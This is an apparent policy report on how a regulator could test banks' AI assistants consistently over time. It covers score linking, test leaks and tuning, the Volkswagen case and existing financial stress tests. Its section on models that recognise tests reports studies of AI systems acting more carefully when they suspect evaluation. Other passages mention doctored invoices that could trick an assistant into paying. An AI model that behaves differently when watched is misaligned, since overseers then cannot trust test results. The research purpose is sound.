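The reference system helps separate the two explanations. Suppose it is unchanged between rounds but scores 88% in round one and 82% in round two. The new tasks are then about six points harder. A bank that scored 90% and then 84% has kept its level, and one that scored 90% both times has improved.

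The six-point figure is also an estimate. With 500 fresh tasks in each round, the margin of error on the drop in the reference system's score is about 4.4 points, so the new tasks could be anywhere from under two to over ten points harder. Testing more banks doesn't reduce this error, because the regulator makes the same adjustment to every bank's score. Using several reference systems built on different models helps more, because any one of them may happen to be weak on a few of the new tasks.

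Subtracting six points from everyone is also crude. An assistant that completed 99% of the old tasks would probably not drop to 93%, because it has few weaknesses for harder tasks to expose. Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and many of them use item response theory to solve it. In its simplest form, the theory gives each system an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*, and the probability of success is

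1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

If the tasks become harder, every system's odds of success (successes divided by failures) shrink by the same proportion. The reference system's odds fell by about 38%, from 88/12 (7.3) to 82/18 (4.6). The table applies that cut to three banks, treating all tasks within a round as equally hard.

| Round-one score | Equivalent in round two, subtracting six points | Equivalent in round two, cutting the odds by 38% |
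|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 84% | 84.8% |
| 60% | 54% | 48.2% |

The methods give nearly the same result for a bank close to the reference system, but different results for the best and worst banks. A regulator should therefore choose reference systems that cover the range of scores, including a weak one. The full theory requires a separate difficulty estimate for every task, which takes results from many test-takers. An exam board has thousands of pupils, but a regulator may have only 30 banks, several of which rent the same model and so tend to fail on the same tasks. The regulator's estimates for individual tasks would therefore be rough.

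The regulator can also link rounds by repeating some tasks, called anchor items. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks in round two are copies from round one. If the banks' assistants do as well as before on those 100 but worse on the 400 new tasks, the new tasks are probably harder. If they do worse on both, the assistants have probably declined.

This depends on the reference system and the anchor items staying the same. A reference system that the regulator rents through a supplier can change without notice, so the regulator should keep a copy on its own computers and check before each round that the copy still gives roughly the same results as before on a small set of tasks.

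An anchor item can go out of date even if nobody edits it. The correct answer to "What is the overdraft fee?" changes with the fee table, so the testers would need to supply a fixed table with the question. The anchor items must also stay secret, because if developers have seen them, the banks' systems will score higher on them without having improved. Comparing those systems with the reference system can reveal a leak, because the reference system's training ended before the leak. If the banks' systems gain ten points relative to the reference system on the anchor items and none on the new tasks, the regulator should suspect that the anchor items have leaked.

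The marking has to stay the same as well. If a language model marks the answers and the regulator replaces it with a better one, scores may change even though the assistants haven't. To account for this, the regulator can keep the old answers and have the new model mark them again. NAAIMES recommends that testers always use the same marking when they compare systems, and number each version of a test so that anyone can trace a score to its version.

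Reference systems also become less useful over time. One from 2026 may fail nearly every new task by 2030, and then it can no longer show whether round five was harder than round four. The regulator would need to introduce a replacement before then and test both systems in the same round, so that it can convert scores from one to the other. Each conversion adds some error, so comparisons become less reliable the further apart the rounds are.

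### How often to test

An annual round is easy to plan, but its results go out of date quickly. If a bank's supplier replaces its model every three months, a score from March describes the assistant customers use only until June. For the other nine months, the bank has a score for a system it no longer runs.

Testing after every major change would solve this, if the regulator can define "major". In its early work on the most advanced models, the AI Security Institute suggested some triggers for testing, including model updates, new tools, extra training for a specific field, and a higher limit on how much text the model can take in. It also listed outside events, such as the discovery of a new way around a model's safeguards. For a bank's assistant, the regulator might add a higher payment limit or permission to pay new recipients.

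Time is the main constraint on repeated testing. In the institute's planned system, light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The most thorough tests, in which experts attack the AI system, can take several weeks. A regulator that spent three weeks on each of 30 banks would need 90 team-weeks per round, so it could hardly repeat the tests every quarter.

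Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose the regulator retests 40 banks every quarter and flags any score that has moved by more than its 95% margin. Even if no assistant has changed, the regulator will flag about two banks each time. It should test a flagged bank again, on different tasks, before acting.

A mixture of full and light testing seems most workable. The regulator could run a full round with expert attackers once a year and a light automated test after each major change, using some anchor items and some new tasks. Between tests, the bank would monitor its own assistant and report changes. This relies on the bank reporting honestly, which the regulator could check by comparing the reports with the supplier's release dates.

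### A working example: NIST's face recognition tests

Since 2017, NIST has run a benchmark with several of these features for face recognition software, which border agencies and police forces use to check or find identities. NIST used to test in occasional rounds, the last of them in 2014, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*. The current test has no closing date, so developers submit software when they are ready. NIST tests submissions in the order they arrive and publishes results as soon as it has them. In the main tests, a developer can make one submission every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page the agency still updates.

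NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the instructions for a related test on video, describes how developers submit software. The developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to a standard set of commands that NIST publishes. It then runs the software through a checking program, encrypts it and sends NIST a download link. Taking part is free, and developers from any country can enter.

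NIST runs the software itself, on images that it keeps from developers. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) wrote that NIST would not supply examples of the types of image it uses.

The simplest test is verification, in which the software compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person. It can wrongly accept an impostor, called a false match, or wrongly reject a genuine traveller, called a false non-match. Developers can reduce either error by changing how similar two photos must be to count as a match, but this increases the other. NIST therefore compares algorithms at the same false match rate, one in a million for border photos, and ranks them by how many genuine travellers they reject.

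Bank assistants present the same problem. An assistant that avoids wrong payments by passing nearly every request to staff would look very safe in a test that counted only wrong payments. If banks can adjust how cautious their assistants are, a regulator could borrow NIST's approach and compare how many payments the assistants complete at the same rate of wrong payments.

Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* covers the updates of 6 October and 6 November 2026, which included software from 13 new and 25 returning developers. The best algorithms rejected 0.14% of genuine travellers when comparing visa photos with photos taken at the border. The best algorithm rejected 3.72%, about 27 times as many, when one photo came from a self-service kiosk, where people may not face the camera. Algorithms also ranked differently depending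 on the type of photo. For buyers, the type of photo affects accuracy far more than the choice among leading algorithms.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little for most buyers. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that the ten best algorithms on police mugshots were within 0.01 percentage points of each other in September. That is 100 extra rejections per million genuine comparisons, which might matter to a national identity programme but not to an office building. In the same update, a newcomer, Sparktex, rejected only 0.53% of genuine travellers at kiosks, while the other leading algorithms rejected between 3.7% and 4%. The later Biometric Update article names other leaders and doesn't mention Sparktex. A tester should find out why Sparktex's result was so different before anyone uses it as a reference level.

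NIST keeps adding to the programme. A report in December 2019 measured how accuracy differed between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms, and the gaps persist in 2026. In a separate test, the software searches for one face among many, and NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that all have the same rate of false alarms. Results in this test depend on the number of faces searched. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* reports that a newcomer, TrueSight, missed 0.05% of people among 1.6 million faces and 0.06% among three million, but fell behind its rivals on NIST's larger collections. Since October 2026, new entrants to the search test have had to reach a minimum accuracy in verification first, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The minimum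 applies only to entering the test and does not restrict sales of the software.

Neurotechnology, a participating company, counts 451 developers in the benchmark's verification table. Developers choose whether to enter and which version to submit, so the table may make the market as a whole look better than it is. A regulator that required every bank to take part would get more representative results.

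Face recognition is also easier to test than a bank's assistant. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so NIST needs no language model to mark the answers. NIST receives the software as a finished file, so each score belongs to one exact version, and Biometric Update advises buyers to name that version in their contracts. NIST could also run an old version on new photos to check whether the new photos are harder, so any past submission could serve as a reference system. A bank usually can't hand over its assistant as a file, because the model runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier can withdraw it.

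### What happened when several countries ran the same tests

Language models are harder to test consistently, even when experts test the same model on the same questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now NAAIMES, showed this in a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, including one of school maths problems.

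On the maths problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, while the final American and British scores were 96.4% and 94.8%. The published margins of error for those two scores were about half a point, so chance could not explain the gap. The teams shared their code and records and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how long the model could reason. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%. Without such corrections, a bank could get 90% from one contractor and 96% from another for the same model.

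A reading test that included unanswerable questions produced a wider gap, this time because the teams used different methods, not because anyone made a mistake. On a 100-point scale that combines completeness and accuracy, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions, while the others used basic ones. The American test therefore came closer to measuring the best the model could do, while the other two measured how it did with little help. The institutes concluded that testers should agree on methods and record them before they start, and report a range of results for different instructions.

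Singapore ran the second exercise for the whole group, which avoided most of the differences between testers, but marking was still a problem. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. A language model marked the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its marks. The model and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. A regulator could accept a marking model that makes the same mistakes for every bank, but one that makes more mistakes in some languages would distort comparisons between banks whose customers speak different languages.

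The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two models faced 156 tasks, involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. On average, one model acted safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Human annotators and the two marking models disagreed even more than before, on 15% to 41% of tasks depending on the model and language. The marking models were usually more lenient than people.

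With only 156 tasks per language and a single run, the margins of error are wide. The better model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of nearly ten points. If we treat these as separate samples, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points, so chance could explain it. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

The pass rates were far lower than in the second exercise, where people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are less safe than chatbots, but caution that the models, tasks and topics differed. Nobody had tested the same system in both exercises, so the network could not tell how much of the fall came from the models and how much from the tasks.

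For a separate set of hacking tasks, the British, EU and Australian testers did establish a common starting point by running the same tests with the same settings. They then changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference, though one model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output. The choice of benchmark mattered most, because one of the two benchmarks was so much harder that both models failed most of its tasks.

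The teams also found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, so ten attempts were hardly better than five. This makes sense because repeating a task reduces the effect of luck on that task's result, but not the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks, and the two hacking benchmarks had only 40 and 79 tasks. A regulator with money for 5,000 attempts would usually learn more about the average score across a task bank from 1,000 tasks with five attempts each than from 500 tasks with ten.

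The tests contained faults. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The records showed signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but Seah and colleagues think the faults may have lowered the scores. If a regulator kept a broken task as an anchor item, the error would recur in every round, and fixing the task would make every bank appear to improve.

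The network turned these lessons into shared guidance in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's article *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed on in the winter, including that testers should describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. The best-practice document followed in July. It advises testers to calculate in advance how many tasks they need to detect a difference of a given size, and to avoid tests so easy that all the best models score about the same. The pilot's maths problems were already too easy in this way, as every institute ended up near 95% on them.

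The members also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but they did not agree on how. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute has since published suggestions, such as building realistic test environments and scoring how a system reached a result as well as the result. The network plans to write guidance on agents next.

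## How test questions leak and how systems are tuned to pass

Anchor items and reference systems let a regulator compare one round with the next, but only while the test still measures what it measured at the start. A test repeated every year gives suppliers and banks time to prepare for it. Its questions can get into a model's training data, and developers can tune a system to the test's style. A bank may submit a different system from the one its customers use. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

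### Questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. If a regulator publishes its tasks, or a contractor posts them by accident, later models may train on the questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

Suppose an assistant completes 85% of the tasks its model has never seen and all of the tasks its model has memorised. If the model has memorised 100 leaked tasks in a round of 500, the assistant's score rises from 85% to 88%. That rise is about equal to the margin of error on 500 tasks, so regulators could not detect the leak from the score alone.

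A model may need to see a test question only once in training to score better on it. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text that included items from well-known tests. They chose at random which items to leave out and which to repeat, up to 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. The models mostly did no better on the left-out items, so they had memorised answers without learning the skill.

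Models trained on five times as much text memorised less from the same number of copies of the test items. Models trained on the items only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while those trained on them in the last quarter remembered the most. Commercial models train on far more text than these did, so one stray copy on the web probably matters less for them. The greater danger for a regulator is a supplier that tunes a finished model on leaked tasks.

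One way to detect a leak is to reword the questions. A system that has the skill should do about as well on the new wording, while one that memorised the original should do worse. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this on 74 models that other researchers had deliberately tuned on known material. Rewording can make a question harder for every model, so they compared each model's drop in score with that of a clean version of the same model. Models tuned on the leaked test dropped 18.7 percentage points more than their clean versions, on average. Models tuned only on legitimate practice material dropped 1.2 points less, but there were only two of them.

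The check missed models that had trained on a reworded copy of the test, because the original wording was harder for those models. Newly written questions of the same kind exposed them. A regulator should therefore write some fresh questions as well as reword old ones. Even then, Xiao and Cheng warn that a dishonest developer can evade existing detection methods.

They also compared 47 publicly released models and found that rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. A stable ranking is less reassuring for a regulator who sets a pass mark than for someone choosing the best model. If a leak adds six points to every bank's score, the order stays the same, but a bank that should have scored 86% clears a pass mark of 90%. A leak that reaches only some banks does change the order. One of the deliberately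 contaminated models fell 17 places on a maths test when the questions were reworded.

Preventing leaks is more reliable than detecting them. The regulator can withhold test questions from developers and replace a share of them in every round. It can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers can search for the string and remove those files from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on them. But the string won't keep a question out of training data if a developer ignores it or somebody copies the question without it.

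### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tested programming skill with 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model had to fix each problem so that the code passed hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers reviewed each problem, and AI developers came to quote their scores on it whenever they released a model.

OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that a problem's tests rejected correct fixes, for example because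 they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

OpenAI had picked problems that a model failed, so that percentage does not apply to the whole set. It still amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If those problems cannot be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score no more than about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

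Some models had seen the problems or their fixes before being tested. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or precise details of the problem for at least some tasks, and Google's model once did so from little more than the problem's reference number. The two faults made each other worse, because a model that had seen the original fix knew the unstated function name and passed, while a model that worked out a correct fix itself could fail.

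OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may be real, since models were improving quickly. But OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, including some with tests so loose that incomplete fixes passed.

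The audits give a regulator as much reason to worry about flaws in its own tasks as about leaks, since three expert reviews of each problem had not been enough to catch every flaw. It would be sensible to recheck any task that most banks fail, and any that only one supplier's customers pass.

### Tuning to the style of the test

A developer can raise a score without seeing the questions in advance. If last year's tasks were all short, polite requests in English, a bank can train its assistant on thousands of similar requests. The assistant may improve at those and still struggle with a customer who sends half a sentence at a time. Such training breaks no rule, and practice at handling complaints should help real customers who complain. The higher score misleads the regulator only to the extent that the test is narrower than real use.

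Crash tests show the effect. Since 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American insurers' body that crash-tests cars, has run a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many carmakers strengthened that corner. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), the institute took seven small SUVs rated "good" in this test and ran the same crash on the passenger's side. Only one earned "good" again, and the others ranged from "poor" to "acceptable". The sample was small, but the driver's rating was clearly a bad guide to the passenger's safety.

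The institute responded by requiring a decent result in a passenger-side test for its top award, starting with the 2018 model year, as Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports. It was already testing roof strength on only one side, chosen at random, so carmakers had to reinforce both, according to Mays in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*.

A regulator could treat AI assistants the same way. It could publish a long list of conditions, such as long conversations, scanned invoices and customers writing in a second language, and draw a few at random for each round. To find out whether banks had tuned to earlier rounds, it could add a format that no round had used before. Suppose the banks average 96% on familiar formats and 84% on the new one, while the untuned reference system drops by only two points. The new format is then slightly harder,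 and tuning probably explains most of the other ten points of the banks' drop.

### A product built to pass: Volkswagen

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests new cars on rollers in a laboratory, where the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds published in full in the regulations. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised these tests, ran the emission controls fully during them, and switched off key parts of the controls on the road. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the legal limit. By January 2017 the case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties.

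The EPA said it missed the software because diesels were a tiny share of the cars it oversaw, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the rules required, and the agency relied entirely on its standard tests. It learned of the problem from a 2014 study of diesel cars on the road, which West Virginia University did for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Roadside sensors in Colorado had picked up the high emissions earlier, but the EPA used such data only occasionally.

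Since 2015 the EPA has added "special testing", in which technicians vary the standard patterns, try new ones and fit portable instruments to cars on the road. The agency told manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet, without specifying which. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. This case is better evidence that the new controls work than the auditors' general verdict, because the new tests caught a manufacturer that the standard tests had passed. The EPA also tests privately owned cars, which manufacturers have had no chance to prepare.

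The extra tests strained the agency, whose workload had grown while its compliance staff had not. The auditors worried that the agency might drop the tests if money ran short, and told it to write them into its procedures.

A bank could do something similar without special software by submitting an assistant that runs on an expensive model with a low payment limit, then serving its customers with a cheaper model and a higher limit. The tested and live versions could also differ without any dishonesty if the supplier updated the live model and nobody updated the test copy.

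To detect either, testers could pose as customers, using accounts the bank cannot identify as test accounts, and give the live service some of the tasks they gave the submitted copy. Any difference too big to be chance would need an explanation. If the regulator picked six of 30 banks at random each quarter, it would make 24 unannounced checks a year, and any one bank would still have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of going unchecked all year. The regulator should also check banks that have just changed supplier. Live checks suit small payments and fee questions, but testers should still run attacks on a copy.

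The AI equivalent of the Colorado data is the record of what went wrong in use. Suppose a bank's assistant makes 10,000 payments a day, and the test found that it sent 0.1% of payments to the wrong person. The regulator would expect about ten misdirected payments a day. If the bank's refund records show 60 a day, either the test missed something or the live system differs from the one tested. A low number of refunds does not confirm a good score, because customers don't notice or report every error.

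### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes many tests and discussions of testing. It may then behave more carefully than usual when tested, or less carefully if it treats the test as a simulation with no real consequences.

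*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model had to classify 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

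The models were sorting records, not taking the tests, and Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without a prompt. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. The results also depended partly on which model had written the real conversations. Every model that judged the records rated those from Anthropic's models as more like real use, which suggests that some of the sorting relied on style.

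There is other evidence that models notice they are being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which remarked on being tested in 20% of tests at first and 80% by the end of training. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by altering the parts of its internal activity that track whether it is being tested.

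Suppose an assistant suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and in 20% of real ones, and it makes a serious error 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 5% when it isn't. Its error rate is 1.8% in the test (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%) and 4.2% in real conversations (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5%). The test understates the real error rate by more than half, even though the assistant misjudges whether it is being tested in one conversation out of five.

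The distortion is probably small for fee questions, where a model has little reason to act differently. It matters more when a test gives an agent a chance to break a rule. Testers can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Testers can also compare results from realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, or check whether another model can tell the test conversations from real ones. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

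The best remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. Testers can draw single tasks from real requests, or take a whole customer conversation and have the assistant write a new answer to the last message. The unannounced checks on live services also help, because testers use the same interface as everyone else.

### Secret tests and public tests

Keeping test questions secret is the obvious defence against leaks and tuning, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions for faults. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were public, so *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could audit the whole set. It found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The test's maintainers did not reply when told. If a regulator's secret test had as many faults, banks would lose marks for correct work and could not find out why.

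Firms may also refuse to accept a secret test. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Business groups sued it over the opacity of those models, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to propose publishing each model's equations and coefficients every year and inviting comments (Federal Reserve, 2025). That could help a bank shift towards assets whose risks the models understate. Public comment also takes time. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models.

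Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose that testers draw on a protected pool of questions that they keep renewing, with open procedures and independent oversight. They reason that a test becomes less valid when its questions are published, because developers train on them, but that open procedures make it more trustworthy by letting outsiders see how the testers choose, check and mark the questions. NIST's face recognition test is already close to this design.

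Several mixed designs are possible, and each wears out in its own way.

| Design | What outsiders can check | How it wears out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method and public tasks | Everything | Quickly, through training data and tuning | Frequent replacement of the whole test |
| Public method and secret tasks, with public samples | The method and the samples | Slowly, through leaks and tuning to the samples | Secure handling and independent reviewers |
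| Secret tasks, published after one use | Everything, one round late | Each task serves once | A full set of new tasks every round |
| Public templates with secret details | The method and the templates | Through tuning to the templates | Low per task, but the tasks are all alike |

A template might be "pay this invoice", with the name, amount and layout chosen at random on the day of the test. This would work for testing routine payments, and a bank that trained its system on the template would at least be preparing it for something customers need. It works poorly for testing attacks, because fraudsters do not follow templates.

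Publishing tasks after one use is the fairest design for the banks, because they can challenge any task they think is faulty. But the regulator could not keep any tasks as anchor items, and it would have to write a new set for every round. If each task took four hours to write and check, a round of 500 would take 2,000 hours, or about 50 working weeks for one person.

Secrecy does not stop tasks from wearing out, either. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the power of a question to tell systems apart is

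*φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best systems, and *z* runs from 0 for a question nobody has seen to 1 for one that developers know completely. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty and ability match. Secrecy keeps *z* low but has no effect on *c*, so questions become too easy as systems improve. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacing them to climb ever more steeply, because few experts can write questions that the best models fail. This is an assumption of the model, though they support it with data on what micro1, a platform for expert labour, pays its specialists.

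The assumption matters less for a bank regulator than for someone ranking the world's best models. The regulator wants every assistant to quote the right fee, and a question they all answer correctly still works as a minimum check. Costs will probably rise for attack tests, because testers have to keep up with attackers.

Test tasks are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on a supplier's computers. Every task the regulator sends to a bank's assistant passes through the supplier's systems, which may log it. EU rules on official model tests already cover disabling logs. NIST avoids the problem in its face recognition tests by running the software itself. For rented models, the regulator could ask suppliers to delete test records, but it would still have to treat any task it had used as partly exposed.

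For the bank assistants, publishing the method but keeping most tasks secret seems the best compromise. The regulator could publish around 50 sample tasks so that banks know what to expect. If a bank scored much higher on these than on the secret tasks, that would suggest tuning. After each round, the regulator could show each bank the tasks its assistant failed, hear any challenges, and retire those tasks. It could not disclose or retire the anchor items, so independent reviewers, sworn to secrecy, would have to check them. Attacks that worked should stay secret for longer, at least until the affected banks have fixed the weakness, because fraudsters could use them too.

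## What financial regulators already test

Financial regulators have tested firms repeatedly for years, sometimes with methods they keep secret. Most of these tests check whether intruders can break into a firm, whether customers can still make payments after a failure, or whether a bank has enough capital to survive a recession. Because they test the firm rather than its AI, a bank could do well in all of them with a poor AI assistant or no AI.

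### Attacking a bank's live systems

A threat-led penetration test is a controlled attack on a firm's live systems that imitates a real attacker. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms chosen by the authorities to undergo similar tests, normally at least every three years.

1. The authority tells the firm that its turn has come. A small control group inside the firm lists the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as payments, and the systems behind them. The authority has to agree to this scope. Nobody warns the security staff.
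2. A threat-intelligence company studies who might attack this particular firm and how. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed computers and details about employees, then writes scenarios that copy the methods of real criminal or state-backed groups.
3. Testers, usually from an outside company, act out the scenarios on the live systems. Under the DORA rules this lasts at least twelve weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can still examine the inner defences. The control group can also halt the test if it endangers real services.
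4. The testers reveal themselves to the security staff. The two sides compare records and replay parts of the attack to find out what the staff missed.
5. The firm writes a plan to repair the weaknesses, and its supervisors follow it up. Under DORA, the authority also issues an attestation, which lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of ordering their own. It confirms that the test followed the rules, and says nothing about whether the firm is secure.

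Suppose testers trick a bank employee into giving up a password and use it to reach the payment system. The bank learns something important, but nothing about its AI assistant, which the testers never touched. If the control group put the assistant in scope, the testers might use a doctored invoice to get it to make a payment. This would expose one route into the bank, but it would not give an attack success rate, and the result could not be compared with that of a bank tested against a different simulated attacker.

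The leg-up would be useful in an AI test, though. If an assistant's filter blocks every doctored invoice, testers learn nothing about the payment limits behind the filter. They could ask the bank to let one invoice through and see whether the limits stop the payment.

AI currently features in these tests mainly as a tool for attackers. The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

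### Rehearsing a breakdown

The Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) deals with what happens after an attack or failure. The Bank of England describes a hypothetical disruption, and firms work out how it would affect them and how they would respond, without anyone attacking a live system. In the 2024 round, firms that provide or use wholesale financial services supplied data and attended workshops. The Bank then considered whether the disruption could spread through financial losses, halted operations or a loss of confidence.

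The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the test as "exploratory". Participation is voluntary. The Bank invites all systemically important firms in rotation and publishes the findings by theme.

The 2022 round, then called the Cyber Stress Test, asked firms to model corrupted data in a retail payment scheme. It showed that firms should plan how to limit harm to customers, for instance by giving them credit, as well as how to reroute payments. The test led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, to revise its "impact tolerance" for disruption to payments. That tolerance is an official reference level, but it describes how much disruption the financial system can bear, so a regulator could not use it to score an assistant.

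The 2024 round showed that firms need to understand what happens when they disconnect from one another. This could matter for AI agents too. If one bank's agent began sending fraudulent payments, other firms might cut off the whole bank and stop its genuine payments as well.

The 2026 round, which began in April, covers the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. For the 2027 test, it plans a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Business Quarter reports that the test will examine how individual firms and the sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services.

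In one plausible version, attackers use such a model to find a flaw in software that several banks share, and payments stop at all of them on the same morning. The Bank would learn how quickly each bank expects to recover and whose payments it would send first. The Bank would not learn whether any bank's assistant is accurate, and none of the banks would need to use the attackers' model.

The Bank's reasons for the new scenario are also mostly about security. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* finds that growing AI capabilities are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact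 on their risks within two years.

### Parliament's call for AI stress tests

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. The committee had heard that AI trading could make investors all sell at once and, in the worst case, cause a financial crisis. According to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*, it had also heard that British firms rely heavily on a few American technology companies. The committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

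Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter that the committee published in April. Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA’s AI testing initiative* quotes her as saying that the Bank had "invested heavily" in analysing the risks. One of the two pieces of work described in the letter is an analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. According to the letter, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, this will feed into the Bank's wider stress testing.

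The other is a set of simulations, which the Bank is running with international partners, of AI agents trading in financial markets. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the simulations focus on "herding", in which many traders do the same thing at once and deepen a fall in prices. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report, says researchers are also looking at remedies, such as adjusting the agents' objectives to take account of public policy goals.

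Testing the agents one at a time would probably miss this danger. Suppose 20 funds each use an agent that sells shares worth 1% of a normal day's trading when the price drops by 3%. Each agent looks prudent in its own test. But if all 20 react to the same drop, they try to sell 20% of a normal day's trading at once, which pushes the price down further and may prompt others to sell. A regulator can see this only by running the agents together, and even then the result depends on how closely the simulated agents and market resemble real ones.

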